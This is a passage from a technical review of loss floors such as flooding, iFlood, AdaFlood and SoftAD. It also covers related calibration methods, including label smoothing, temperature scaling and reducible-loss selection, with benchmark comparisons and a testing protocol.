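| Objective whose gradient shrinks | The expected SoftAD objective | A smoothed upper bound on the expected flooding objective |
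| Quantity bounded over T steps | Average gradient norm, about T^(−1/4) | Average squared gradient norm, about T^(−1/2) |
| Type of guarantee | High probability | On average |
| Smoothness required of the loss | On average over examples | For every example |

The rates are essentially the same, because one is for the gradient norm and the other for its square. They are slow, since halving the bound on the norm takes about 16 times as many steps. The flooding result applies to batches of one example, for which flooding is the same as a shared per-example floor. The SoftAD result also needs momentum, clipped gradients and steps of a set length.

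Both proofs assume that each step uses a fresh, independent example, which rules out overfitting through repeated passes over a fixed data set. The results therefore don't address the problem floors are meant to solve. A stationary point may also be a poor model. The results mainly support the claim that SoftAD is easier to optimise, because its guarantee applies to the objective itself.

### When fitting noise does little harm

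Fitting random variation doesn't always make predictions worse, although the case for a floor depends on the assumption that it does. In double descent, test error falls as a model gets larger, rises as the model becomes just able to fit every training label, and then falls again. Ishida and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues (2019) with the name and trace the effect back at least to 1992 work on linear regression.

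Suppose, for example, that we fit a linear regression to 100 training examples whose labels are pure noise with variance σ², so the best prediction is always zero. The inputs have p independent, normally distributed features. If p is below 100, least squares gives a unique fit. If p is above 100, many choices of weights fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The expected extra squared error on new inputs is p/(99 − p) times σ² when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times σ² when p is above 101.

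| Features | Expected squared error on training data | Extra squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 50 | 0.50σ² | 1.02σ² |
| 90 | 0.10σ² | 10σ² |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1σ² |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01σ² |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11σ² |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01σ² |

The last four models all have zero training loss, but their extra errors range from 11.1σ² to 0.01σ². With 10,000 features, the model can reproduce the noise by putting a tiny weight on each. A new input has different feature values, so those small contributions largely cancel. Theorists call this benign overfitting. A floor could reduce the largest model's error by at most 0.01σ².

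Real problems also contain a pattern to learn, which adds another condition. Suppose one strong feature with mean square v carries the pattern, and each of the p weak features has variance s². With n examples and many weak features, the smallest-weights fit keeps about nv/(nv + ps²) of the true coefficient on the strong feature. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and v = 1, it keeps 99% when s² is 0.0001, but only 1% when s² is 1. Overfitting is benign here only if there are many more weak features than examples and their combined variance, ps², is small compared with nv.

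#### Good decisions with bad probabilities

Whether the overfitting is benign for probabilities depends on the loss function. In the 80% example with 100 labels coded as 0 and 1, a constant input of 1 and 10,000 weak features with s² = 0.0001, the least-squares fit with the smallest weights reproduces every training label exactly. Its predictions on new inputs are usually within 0.06 of 0.79, which is close to the true probability.

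Cross-entropy behaves differently, because it keeps pushing the scores up. The weak features memorise the labels, and the score from the constant input grows as well. An approximate calculation for gradient descent with small steps gives:

| Training loss | Typical probability of "positive" on new inputs | Expected loss on new inputs | Error rate on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% |
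| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 1.22 | 20% |

The model's decisions stay as good as possible in every row, even the last three, where it fits every noisy label. But its probabilities become steadily more overconfident. This overfitting is benign under a theorem that bounds only the error rate on new data, but not under a bound on the expected cross-entropy.

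In this example, stopping the loss at 0.1 would avoid most of the damage, even though 0.1 is only a fifth of the irreducible loss and the training error is already zero. Ishida and colleagues saw test loss fall a second time during flooded training, but they leave open whether this is connected with the earlier results on model size.

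## Testing whether a floor improved the model

On clean benchmark data, loss floors have usually changed test accuracy by less than a percentage point, sometimes for the worse. They have improved test loss much more than accuracy, at least compared with ordinary training that runs to the last epoch. The clearest gains in accuracy have come from per-example floors on data with many wrong labels.

### Accuracy on clean images

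Ishida and colleagues tested flooding on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits), Kuzushiji-MNIST (characters from old Japanese texts) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They trained each network for 500 epochs, held out 15% or 20% of the training images for validation, and used validation accuracy to choose a floor between 0 and 0.10.

The 24 comparisons cover various networks and regularisers, with and without early stopping. Flooding had higher test accuracy in 18 of them and ordinary training in four. In the other two, the selected floor was zero. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with randomly cropped and flipped images and a falling learning rate, where flooding raised accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61%. Without those additions, ordinary training reached 75.38% and flooding 75.31%, a difference of seven images out of 10,000. On the other data sets, no gain exceeded 0.93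 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues and Bae and colleagues later ran flooding as a baseline for their own methods, using an 18-layer ResNet instead of a 44-layer one. The figures are test accuracy in per cent, and the first two rows are without early stopping:

| Experiment | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, flooding | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishida and colleagues, plain | 75.38 | 75.31 | 46.00 | 45.83 |
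| Ishida and colleagues, augmentation and falling learning rate | 88.05 | 89.61 | 63.38 | 63.70 |
| Xie and colleagues, five runs | 94.59 | 94.58 | 78.24 | 78.63 |
| Bae and colleagues, no weight decay, three runs | 87.80 | 87.57 | 56.59 | 55.88 |
| Bae and colleagues, weight decay, three runs | 90.35 | 90.09 | 61.49 | 60.96 |

In the last two rows, flooding's deficits on CIFAR-10 are smaller than one standard error of the difference, so they could easily be due to chance. The 0.53-point deficit on CIFAR-100 with weight decay is about three standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. Bae and colleagues report the same numbers in their 2023 preprint and 2024 journal version.

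Per-example floors did somewhat better. Xie and colleagues found that iFlood beat ordinary training by 0.36 points on CIFAR-10, 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.34 on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues found smaller gains for iFlood with weight decay, 0.22 and 0.14 points on the two CIFAR sets, which are within the variation between runs. AdaFlood gained 0.47 and 0.82 points on the same sets. In their SVHN experiments, no floor changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

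The journal version also tests whether AdaFlood still helps alongside other regularisers. On CIFAR-100, AdaFlood beat ordinary training by 1.11 percentage points when both used early stopping, weight decay and dropout. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, reduced that advantage to 0.42 points and left Flooding and iFlood within 0.03 points of ordinary training. CutMix raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 62.04% to 67.08%, a far larger gain than any floor gave.

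AdaFlood uses an auxiliary network, which ordinary training lacks, so it is useful that Bae and colleagues compared it with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns partly from another's predicted probabilities. With weight decay, distillation reached 90.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.29% on CIFAR-100, while AdaFlood reached 90.82% and 62.31%. An extra network alone doesn't seem to explain AdaFlood's gain on CIFAR-100, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is small.

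### Why the results differ

One reason is that the searches covered different ranges of floors. Ishida and colleagues included zero, so their search could select ordinary training if no floor helped on the validation data. Xie and colleagues and Bae and colleagues started their searches at 0.01 on the CIFAR sets, so flooding had to use a floor even where none was useful.

**Data splits and tuning.** Bae and colleagues trained on 80% of the original training images. They say their accuracies are lower than those of Xie and colleagues partly because they did not tune on the test set. But Xie and colleagues' appendix describes a separate validation set made from a tenth of the training data. Tuning the floor on test data couldn't explain most of the difference, because Xie and colleagues' accuracy was also higher with ordinary training, which has no floor, by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.8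 points on CIFAR-100. The networks or training schedules probably differed too.

Early stopping can prevent the same damage that a floor is meant to prevent, as it partly did in the synthetic experiments. Bae and colleagues used early stopping in their main comparisons, which may have left flooding less to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because the large gain that Ishida and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 persisted with early stopping (88.06% without flooding, 89.48% with it).

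Ishida and colleagues give no error bars for their image benchmarks. If runs varied as much as Xie and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the difference between one flooded run and one ordinary run would have a standard deviation of 0.33 points. A gain of 1.56 points would then be too large to attribute to chance, but a loss of 0.07 points could easily be chance.

A weak baseline doesn't explain the 1.56-point gain either, because ordinary training also reached about 88% in Bae and colleagues' experiments without weight decay, where flooding didn't help. The gain probably depended on the particular network and training schedule, so it is a poor guide to what flooding will do elsewhere.

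The researchers who re-tested flooding were also proposing alternatives to it. Their tests are independent, but they had less reason to search for flooding's best settings.

### Language tasks and advertising clicks

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model BERT for three to five epochs on each of the nine GLUE benchmark tasks. Compared with ordinary training, iFlood's average score over five runs was higher on seven tasks and equal on two, while flooding's was higher on three, lower on four and equal on two.

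Some of these differences are tiny. On the SST-2 film reviews, iFlood gained 0.21 points, or about two of the 872 test sentences. The gain was clearer on the QQP question pairs, where accuracy rose from 90.40% to 91.14% with flooding and 91.22% with iFlood. Label smoothing reached 91.06% there, so most of that improvement didn't require a loss floor.

The small gains and losses on GLUE are not good evidence about how a floor affects training a generative model to predict the next token. BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than current models, and most GLUE tasks have only two or three possible labels. In next-token prediction there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, and the irreducible loss varies greatly from one position to the next.

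A floor suits advertisement click prediction better, since clicks are hard to predict even with a good model. Xie and colleagues trained a network on Criteo, a set of about 45 million advertising records. The probability that a random clicked advertisement got a higher score than a random unclicked one rose from 78.08% with ordinary training to 78.41% with flooding and 79.14% with iFlood. This is a measure of ranking, so it doesn't show whether the predicted click rates were accurate.

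### Wrong training labels

To test floors on noisy data, Xie and colleagues changed 10% to 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and SST-2 to random wrong ones and kept the test labels clean. iFlood had higher test accuracy than both flooding and ordinary training, and its lead grew as they changed more labels.

Bae and colleagues ran similar tests with more noise. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 82% to 59% as the share of changed labels rose from 10% to 60%. iFlood and AdaFlood both clearly beat ordinary training and flooding, and AdaFlood beat iFlood once about half the labels were wrong. On SST-2, all three floors beat ordinary training. AdaFlood and iFlood were about equal up to 30% noise, and AdaFlood did better above that.

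The highest noise level on SST-2 changes half the labels. Because the data set has only two classes, the resulting labels contain no information about the true ones, and ordinary training had an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Any real advantage at that level would have to come from another source, such as clean validation labels, so 40% is the only informative noise level above 30%.

Two teams found that iFlood helps when many labels are wrong, although in the earlier 80% example a shared per-example floor left the model's decisions unchanged. That example assumed that the model reaches its floor on every training example, including the mislabelled ones. A real network may stop training before it does.

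The noise in all of these classification tests was artificial and unrelated to the input. Human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous cases, and they often make the same ones. An auxiliary model can learn these shared mistakes and give the mislabeled examples low floors, so AdaFlood's advantage could be smaller on real annotation errors.

Bae and colleagues also added skewed errors to the recorded values in two regression data sets. On the wine quality data, AdaFlood started slightly ahead of the other methods, and its lead grew as the noise increased. On the Brazilian housing data, the methods were about equal until the noise became strong, and then AdaFlood had the lowest squared error.

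### Predicting when the next event will happen

Bae and colleagues also tested models of event times, using data on Uber pick-ups, Reddit posts and badges awarded on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The models predict a probability density for the time of the next event. A density can be greater than one, so its negative log-likelihood can be below zero, and they searched for flood levels from −50 to 5. The table gives averages over three runs for a recurrent network, which processes the events one at a time. Lower is better except for accuracy, which measures predictions of the event's type.

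| Method | Uber, root mean squared error | Uber, negative log-likelihood | Reddit, negative log-likelihood | Reddit, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.83 | 3.86 | 1.28 | 55.26% |
| Flooding | 64.34 | 4.01 | 1.17 | 57.46% |
| iFlood | 67.07 | 3.97 | 1.11 | 56.59% |
| AdaFlood | 59.69 | 3.75 | 1.09 | 59.02% |

On the Uber data, flooding reduced the squared-error measure by 15% but made the log-likelihood worse. It would therefore be preferable to ordinary training for predicting a single time, but not for predicting the whole distribution. Flooding didn't improve results on every measure, although Bae and colleagues write that all the flooding methods improved generalisation in these tests.

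Bae and colleagues repeated the tests with a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. AdaFlood cut the error on Uber from 71.01 to 54.85, while flooding worsened the log-likelihood on Reddit from 0.82 to 1.02. The uncertainty of these results is unclear because, for three of the four methods, the printed standard errors are identical to those for the recurrent network in every column. This looks like a copying mistake, and it appears in both the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, Bae and colleagues write that AdaFlood significantly outperformed the other methods in most cases. In the journal version, they write "often" instead and add that it was sometimes comparable or slightly worse.

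### Test loss and the gap between test and training loss

Holland and Nakatani re-created flooding's image benchmarks with a constant learning rate, no weight decay and a 34-layer ResNet for the CIFAR sets. They measured the gap between test and training loss after the last of 500 epochs. A later set of runs compared SoftAD with iFlood:

| Data set | Ordinary | Flooding | SoftAD | SoftAD, later runs | iFlood, later runs |
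|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.265 | 1.239 | 1.168 | 1.072 | 1.468 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.603 | 3.114 | 2.701 | 2.696 | 2.558 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.801 | 0.436 | 0.422 | 0.463 | 0.273 |
| SVHN | 0.762 | 0.436 | 0.362 | 0.397 | 0.404 |

Training loss can't be negative, so the test loss is at least as large as the gap between the two. Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 2.303 on CIFAR-10 and 4.605 on CIFAR-100. The ordinarily trained models had higher test losses than these, so their probabilities were worse than uniform guesses by this measure, even though they picked the correct class far more often.

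All the floors greatly reduced the gap, but their ranking is less certain. On CIFAR-10, SoftAD's gap differed by 0.096 between the two sets of runs, more than the 0.071 difference between SoftAD and flooding. On CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, iFlood had a smaller gap than SoftAD.

A useless model can have a small gap between training and test loss. For example, a model that gives every class equal probability has a gap of zero. Floors also raise the training loss, which narrows the gap even if test loss stays the same. On CIFAR-100, the average threshold was 0.22 for SoftAD and 0.01 for flooding. If each method's training loss ended near its threshold, the test losses were roughly 2.92 and 3.12. SoftAD's gap was 0.41 smaller than flooding's, and about half of that difference would then come from SoftAD's higher training loss.

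The plotted test losses support the broader conclusion. Holland and Nakatani found a lower test loss for SoftAD than for ordinary training, flooding and sharpness-aware minimisation on all four image data sets. Accuracy was similar across these methods, though sharpness-aware minimisation was slightly ahead and needed twice as many gradient computations. However, measuring the gap at the last epoch compares floors with ordinary training when it is most overconfident. A network stopped at its lowest validation loss would be a stronger baseline.

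### Calibration

Bae and colleagues measured the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet and weight decay, over three runs:

| Method | Expected calibration error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.31% | 0.24 |
| Flooding | 13.96% | 1.6 |
| iFlood | 19.82% | 2.27 |
| AdaFlood | 5.49% | 0.33 |

AdaFlood's calibration error was 70% lower than that of ordinary training, while its accuracy was only 0.82 points higher. iFlood was no better calibrated than ordinary training. Bae and colleagues expected this because iFlood limits confidence equally on every example, including those that warrant near certainty. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so two methods can have similar values even if one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

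The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, a single-constant correction that worked well for Guo and colleagues. So it shows that AdaFlood can reduce miscalibration, but not that a floor is the best way to do so.

### A test protocol

1. **Choose the competitors.** Compare the floor with ordinary training at the last epoch and with ordinary training stopped at the best validation score. Apply early stopping to the floored model too. If people will use the probabilities, include temperature scaling.

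2. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** If the floor gets ten trial runs, ordinary training should get ten as well, to tune its learning rate, weight decay or stopping point. Count the training of AdaFlood's auxiliary networks as part of its cost.

3. **Run the chosen settings again with new random seeds.** Suppose ten floors work equally well and their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The best of the ten will still be about 0.45 points above average by luck. New seeds and a test set that played no part in the search remove this advantage.

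4. **Use enough runs for the difference that matters.** With the variation that Xie and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, five runs per method give a standard error of about 0.15 points for the difference in accuracy, and eleven give 0.10. The test set adds its own uncertainty. If only one of the two models is right on 5% of 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.22 points, and more training runs can't reduce it.

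5. **Check the test labels.** As with the validation labels, have experts correct them if the truth matters. Otherwise, collect fresh labels from the same process as the training labels.

6. **Report accuracy, test loss and calibration together.** Give the training loss as well, so that readers can see how much of any change in the gap comes from it. Alongside the calibration error, report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

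7. **Separate clean examples from noisy ones.** Add known errors to some training labels, then measure how often the model predicts the recorded label on the correct and incorrect examples. Suppose 20 of every 100 labels are wrong and a floor lowers training accuracy from 100% to 85%. The model may have rejected 15 of the 20 wrong labels, which is what the floor is for, or it may have failed to learn 15 of the 80 correct ones. On the test set, report results separately for inputs on which annotators agree and inputs on which they don't, because a floor that improves the ambiguous cases can make the model needlessly unsure about the easy ones.

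## Other ways to limit confidence, and when to prefer them

A loss floor is one of several ways to keep a model's probabilities from drifting towards 0 and 1. The alternatives change the training targets, the loss formula, the inputs, the length of training or the scores of the finished model.

| Method | What it changes | Does it bound the loss or the confidence? | What it needs and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
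| Loss floor | Direction of training below a set loss | The loss, approximately | A floor to tune; extra networks if floors differ by example |
| Label smoothing | Training targets | Both, if the model fits the targets | Class labels and one setting |
| Confidence penalty | An extra term in the loss | Both, indirectly | One setting |
| Focal loss | Weight of each example | Neither | One setting |
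| Mixup | Inputs and targets | Only on blends of different classes | Inputs that can be averaged |
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | Both, loosely | One setting |
| Early stopping | Which epoch's weights to keep | Neither | Validation data; saves computation |
| Temperature scaling | Scores after training | Neither | Labelled held-out data; very little computation |

Ishida and colleagues argue that flooding, unlike other regularisers, lets the user choose the training loss directly. They are right about most of the methods in the table, but label smoothing also implies a training-loss level that the user can calculate in advance.

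### Label smoothing as an implied floor

Label smoothing replaces each label with a slightly uncertain one. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give the target for class k as y_k(1 − α) + α/K. Here y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, K is the number of classes and α is the amount of smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. If p is the probability of the recorded class, the smoothed loss is

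−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.199 nats at p = 0.95, where the two classes' scores differ by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Any larger difference raises the loss, so the scores stop growing.

The ordinary cross-entropy at that point is −ln 0.95 = 0.051, so label smoothing has the same target probability as a per-example floor of 0.051. It reaches that target through a stable minimum instead of by reversing steps. The table gives the push on the recorded class's score, with positive numbers raising it:

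| Probability of recorded class | Ordinary training | Per-example floor of 0.051 | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.500 | +0.500 | +0.450 |
| 0.9 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.050 |
| 0.95 | +0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | +0.010 | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.049 |

With a floor, the push on the model jumps from +0.05 to −0.05 as its probability for an example's label passes 0.95, so training keeps crossing that point. Label smoothing reduces the push smoothly to zero at 0.95, and it pushes back 49 times as hard as the floor does on a memorised example whose label the model gives probability 0.999.

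For label smoothing with K classes, the smoothing weight that corresponds to an ordinary training loss of b is α = (1 − e^(−b))·K/(K − 1). For ten classes and b = 0.03, α is 0.033. The loss ends at b only if the model can fit every smoothed target.

In the 80% example from earlier sections, a model that memorises every recorded label has an expected loss on fresh labels of 1.48 nats if it gives each recorded label probability 0.99, and 0.99 nats if it gives each 0.95. Its error rate is 32% in both cases. The best uniform softening, which lowers the probability of every recorded label to 0.68, still gives a loss of 0.627, well above the irreducible 0.500, because softening all the labels equally gives the model no information about which ones were flukes.

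#### What label smoothing costs

Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, although some are more plausible than others. Müller and colleagues found that it almost erased information about how closely an individual image resembled the other classes. This can matter when the network is later used as the teacher in knowledge distillation. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%.

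*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that the two methods are generally incompatible. In its experiments on image classification and translation, they were compatible except when there were many classes or some classes were much rarer than others.

Label smoothing can improve calibration while making the likelihood worse. Müller and colleagues found that it cut an English–German translation model's expected calibration error from 5.6% to 1.9% and improved translation quality. But the model trained on ordinary labels had lower test loss at every temperature they tried.

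### Penalising confidence and reweighting examples

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) subtracts β times the entropy of the model's prediction from the loss. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so training balances a better fit against a less certain prediction. With two classes, the loss on a single example is lowest when z·p = 1/β, where p is the correct class's probability and z is its score minus the other class's score. This gives p ≈ 0.95 for β = 0.36. For β = 0.1, p is about 0.99995, so the penalty has little practical effect.

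Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the labeled class. It was designed to reduce the influence of easy background regions when training object detectors. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 gets about 3% of the gradient it would get from plain cross-entropy. The gradient still always favors raising p, so focal loss slows the growth of confidence without bounding it.

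These methods distort the model's probabilities even when it hasn't memorised anything. The next table uses the 80% example and compares a model that can't tell the inputs apart with one that memorises each label:

| Training loss | Probability of "positive" if inputs look alike | Expected loss | Probability of recorded label if memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.500 | approaches 1 |
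| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.503 | 0.95 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.514 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.63 | 0.571 | approaches 1 slowly |

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that label smoothing and focal loss lack this property. Training with them therefore distorts the predicted probabilities, which can partly cancel the overconfidence of an overfitted model but makes a well-fitted model underconfident. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) describes dual focal loss, a variant that also uses the probability of the second most likely class to counter this underconfidence.

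### Mixup and weight decay

Mixup trains on blends of random pairs of examples. If a blend is 70% cat image and 30% dog image, the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the loss can't fall below 0.611. If both images are cats, the target is 1 for cat, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0. Mixup needs inputs that can be averaged, so it suits images better than raw text. It also assumes that labels change in proportion as inputs blend, and *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) cites recent work on the limits of such simple combinations.

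Weight decay limits confidence indirectly, because large scores usually need large weights. Suppose a single weight w is the score for one positive example, and the penalty is (λ/2)w². Training then settles at a probability of 0.966 if λ is 0.01 and 0.9993 if λ is 0.0001. In a deep network, the limit also depends on the architecture and the data, so users have to find a good λ by trial and error.

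Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone may set it too low for good calibration. When Guo and colleagues increased weight decay on a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked.

### Temperature scaling

After training, temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by one positive number, the temperature T. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's decisions and accuracy don't change.

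The user chooses T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples the model did not train on. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the model makes at least one mistake on those examples, this problem is easy and has a single best T. At that T, the model's average loss equals the average loss implied by its own probabilities. In the 80% example, a model that always answers 0.99 has an implied average loss of 0.056 but an actual average loss of 0.929. Setting T to 3.3 changes its answer to 0.8 and both losses to 0.500.

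Fitting the temperature T on a small calibration set can make overconfidence worse. If the model classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. A model with 97% accuracy has about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never make the model more confident.

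Temperature scaling can correct a model's average confidence, but it can't fix errors in what the model has learned. Suppose a network has memorised flukes and repeats them on new cases that closely resemble its training examples. If the predictions it makes with probability 0.99 are right only 68% of the time, a temperature of about 6.1 lowers that probability to 0.68. The wrong labels still rank first, and the error rate is still 32%. Another model might separate the reliable cases from the unreliable ones, but temperature scaling can't do that when both have the same scores.

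The fitted temperature also depends on the calibration data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that correcting probabilities after training improves calibration on similar data but doesn't by itself help the model with unfamiliar data. A hospital that changes its scanner may need to fit a new temperature, and perhaps a new model.

### Stopping for accuracy, then rescaling

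Early stopping adds almost no overhead and can save computation, but a stopping epoch that works well in one run may work poorly in the next. Ishida and colleagues add that this makes early stopping awkward to combine with tuning procedures that retrain the model several times.

Validation loss can rise while the model is still getting better at telling the classes apart, so Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This separates an error of scale, which is easy to fix later, from a loss of useful information.

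Tests of the rule used two image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with each network trained ten times per data set. Applying temperature scaling after the usual rule clearly beat the usual rule alone, and the new rule, which chooses the epoch by the scaled loss, did better still. On tabular data, the new rule helped on most data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on small ones were noisy.

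### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Horowitz and Gal provide a direct test of whether changes to training still help after temperature scaling. They chose each method's settings by validation loss and report average test loss over several runs. Covertype consists of tabular data about forests, and 20 Newsgroups of forum posts sorted by topic:

| Data set and network | Ordinary | Focal | Smoothing | Ordinary, scaled | Focal, scaled | Smoothing, scaled |
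|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 | 0.157 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.496 | 1.482 | 1.442 | 1.495 | 1.456 |
| Covertype | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.259 |
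| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.641 | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.636 |

In all five image settings, ordinary training with temperature scaling had a lower loss than label smoothing, whether or not label smoothing was also scaled. Before scaling, focal loss did much better than ordinary training on the CIFAR sets, but scaling removed nearly all of that advantage in three of the four CIFAR settings. On Covertype, focal loss did far worse than ordinary training, and scaling closed only part of the gap. Label smoothing's clear success was on 20 Newsgroups, where scaling alone couldn't match it.

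Horowitz and Gal also propose their own method, NeSCal, which penalises a network for giving very different predictions to examples that it represents similarly. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest loss in seven of eight image and tabular settings. It lengthened training on the CIFAR datasets by less than 1%. With noisy training labels, it had lower calibration error than ordinary training in all four tests, but lower loss in only one.

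*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate calibration data. The simplest version trains the network's last layer with a lower learning rate than the rest. On three image data sets, the jointly trained versions generally matched or beat the corresponding corrections fitted after training, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Both parts of the network still minimise cross-entropy on the training data, so the method sets no limit on confidence if training continues.

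*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of corrections applied after training. It covers nearly 2,000 pairs of models and data sets, and ranks methods by the Brier score, the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The benefit varied greatly with the kind of model. In 20 image experiments with several classes, the best correction beat about 95% of its rivals on average, while the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20%. Correction made little difference in 832 two-class experiments with older kinds of tabular model, where the best correction beat about 60% of its rivals and the uncorrected model beat about 50%.

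Structured matrix scaling, which recombines the scores of all the classes and restrains the fit to avoid overfitting, did best overall with several classes. Ordinary matrix scaling has the same number of parameters but barely improved on temperature scaling. Some of the *CalArena* team had invented structured matrix scaling, so an independent test would be valuable. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on expected calibration error but often made the Brier score worse, so it is better not to choose a method by calibration error alone.

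None of these comparisons includes a loss floor, and *CalArena* doesn't cover language models.

### Training on examples that can still be learned

Uniform softening treats a clear photograph and a random label alike. Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, instead choose which examples to train on. They first train a small model on held-out data. Then, from each large batch, they select the examples with the highest reducible loss:

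reducible loss = current model's loss − held-out model's loss

An example that the current model has already learned has a low first term. A mislabelled example usually has a high second term, because the other data support a different label. In both cases the difference is small or negative, so training tends to skip the example.

AdaFlood uses the same difference, since its floor is also a held-out loss. Suppose a model gives a randomly assigned negative label a probability of 0.99, while the held-out model gives it 0.2. The reducible loss is 0.010 − 1.609 = −1.599. AdaFlood then takes a step to raise the loss on this example, whereas selection only leaves it out. Selection therefore works best from the start of training, before the model has memorised the bad labels.

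Skipping the rarer outcomes doesn't teach the model to ignore them, because selection steers the model towards the held-out model's probability. In the 80% example, if the current model predicts 0.5, positive labels have a reducible loss of 0.470 and negative ones −0.916, so the rule favours positives. If the prediction rises to 0.9, the values become −0.118 and 0.693, and the rule favours negatives. The two are equal at 0.8, the held-out model's probability. If that probability is wrong, selection steers the model towards the wrong value. Like AdaFlood's floors, the rule can also treat rare but predictable examples as noise.

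*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) extends the idea to agents that learn from their own experience. In *Rho-1*, Lin and colleagues (2024) apply a similar rule to the tokens in a language model's training text. They train a reference model on high-quality text, then train the main model only on the tokens with the greatest excess loss over the reference. Suppose a character's name in a story has a loss of 6.0 under the main model and 5.8 under the reference, while a step in a calculation has losses of 2.0 and 0.3. The name has the higher loss, but the calculation step has the higher excess loss (1.7 against 0.2), so it is the better choice for training.

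*ssToken* (2025) describes the pattern behind this choice. During further training, a token's loss can stay high, rise, fall or stay low, and Lin and colleagues prioritize tokens whose loss falls. *ssToken* says reference-based selection improves substantially on training on all tokens, but calls for more practical and flexible methods. When the reference model is trained on chosen text, excess loss also depends on how much a token resembles that text, so a low excess loss doesn't prove that the token is unpredictable.

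### Matching the method to the problem

| Observed problem | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are good but confidence is too high throughout | Temperature scaling | Test loss as well as calibration error |
| Confidence is wrong by different amounts for different classes | Regularised matrix scaling | Accuracy, because decisions can change |
| Validation loss rises while validation error still falls | Choose the epoch by loss after temperature scaling | Whether the result repeats across seeds |
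| Validation loss stays high after scaling and errors increase | Earlier stopping, more weight decay or mixup | Whether the model still learns difficult cases |
| No labelled data are left for calibration | Label smoothing or a slower last layer | Test loss, since label smoothing can raise it |
| Many labels are wrong at random | Reducible-loss selection or AdaFlood | Rare classes that resemble noise |
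| The target is a number and the model memorises noise | A per-example floor | Error on clean held-out values |
| Annotators make the same mistakes repeatedly | Better labels | Agreement with expert judgements |
| Confidence is lower than accuracy | Weaker smoothing, focal loss or floor | Whether overfitting returns |
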